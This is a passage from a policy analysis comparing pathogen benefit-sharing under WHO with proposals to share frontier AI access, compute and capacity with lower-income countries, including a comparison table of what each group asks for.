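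The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity. This is closer to trading access for restraint, but recipients would promise nothing, so nobody would have to check compliance.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the companies' model outputs to build competitors, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The terms don't limit whether a customer may publish the weights of a model it has built by other means. Reuters describes training on a stronger model's outputs as common, so the companies evidently have difficulty enforcing even the narrower condition they do impose.

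Belfield would allow licensed organisations in partner countries to hold copies of a shared frontier model, with monitoring to prevent them from copying or transferring it. That would protect the provider's weights, but the recipient could still publish a model of its own unless the contract also prohibited that. No public agreement includes such a term, though a private one may.

### What poorer countries ask for

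According to *Access and benefit sharing* (2025), governments that provide pathogens ask for control over access and a share of the results. In the WHO talks, developing countries have also asked for factories and technical capacity.

Poorer countries' requests on AI seem closest to this last demand. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that these countries emphasise control over AI for their own development and sovereignty as AI economies. They warn that benefit-sharing arranged around American or Chinese interests could leave recipients dependent on the United States or China.

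*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. It also calls for AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Its precedents are the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement and the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. Like the other proposals, it does not use the PIP Framework as a model.

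Both works are by researchers, so they are weaker evidence of what governments want in 2026 than the draft contracts that more than 80 states have supported at WHO. Poorer countries' needs also differ. One with a large software industry may want chips while another needs cheap access to a finished model. Dennis and colleagues recommend a forum where governments could state these preferences, and suggest that the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance or the series of AI summits could serve as one.

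| | Pathogen providers | Lower-income countries seeking AI benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What they can withhold | Samples, and sequences not yet published | Market access, some data, minerals or electricity |
| Products they want | Vaccines, treatments and tests | Models and applications |
| Capacity they want | Factories, laboratories and training | Computing power, skills and local AI industries |
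| Control they want | Consent and a say in how others use samples | The ability to develop, adapt and regulate AI themselves |

Most countries have no frontier model to withhold, so Wiaterek and Snoeij look to markets for leverage. They suggest India as a possible leader because it was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. Belfield points to security, since misuse of AI in a poorer country can harm richer ones, as a laboratory accident there could. That would give rich countries a self-interested reason to help.

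The request for control is hard to reconcile with a limit on open release. An open-weight model lets a country adapt AI to its own languages and run it without a foreign company's permission. India has made open models a core part of its plan to develop local applications, according to Dennis and colleagues.

O'Keefe's offer of reserved computing capacity might partly meet the request for control, particularly if the servers were in the recipient's country and local engineers could adapt the models on them. A government that mainly wanted reliable public services might accept such an arrangement, but one that wanted the freedom to ignore Washington or Beijing would still have reason to build or download its own model.
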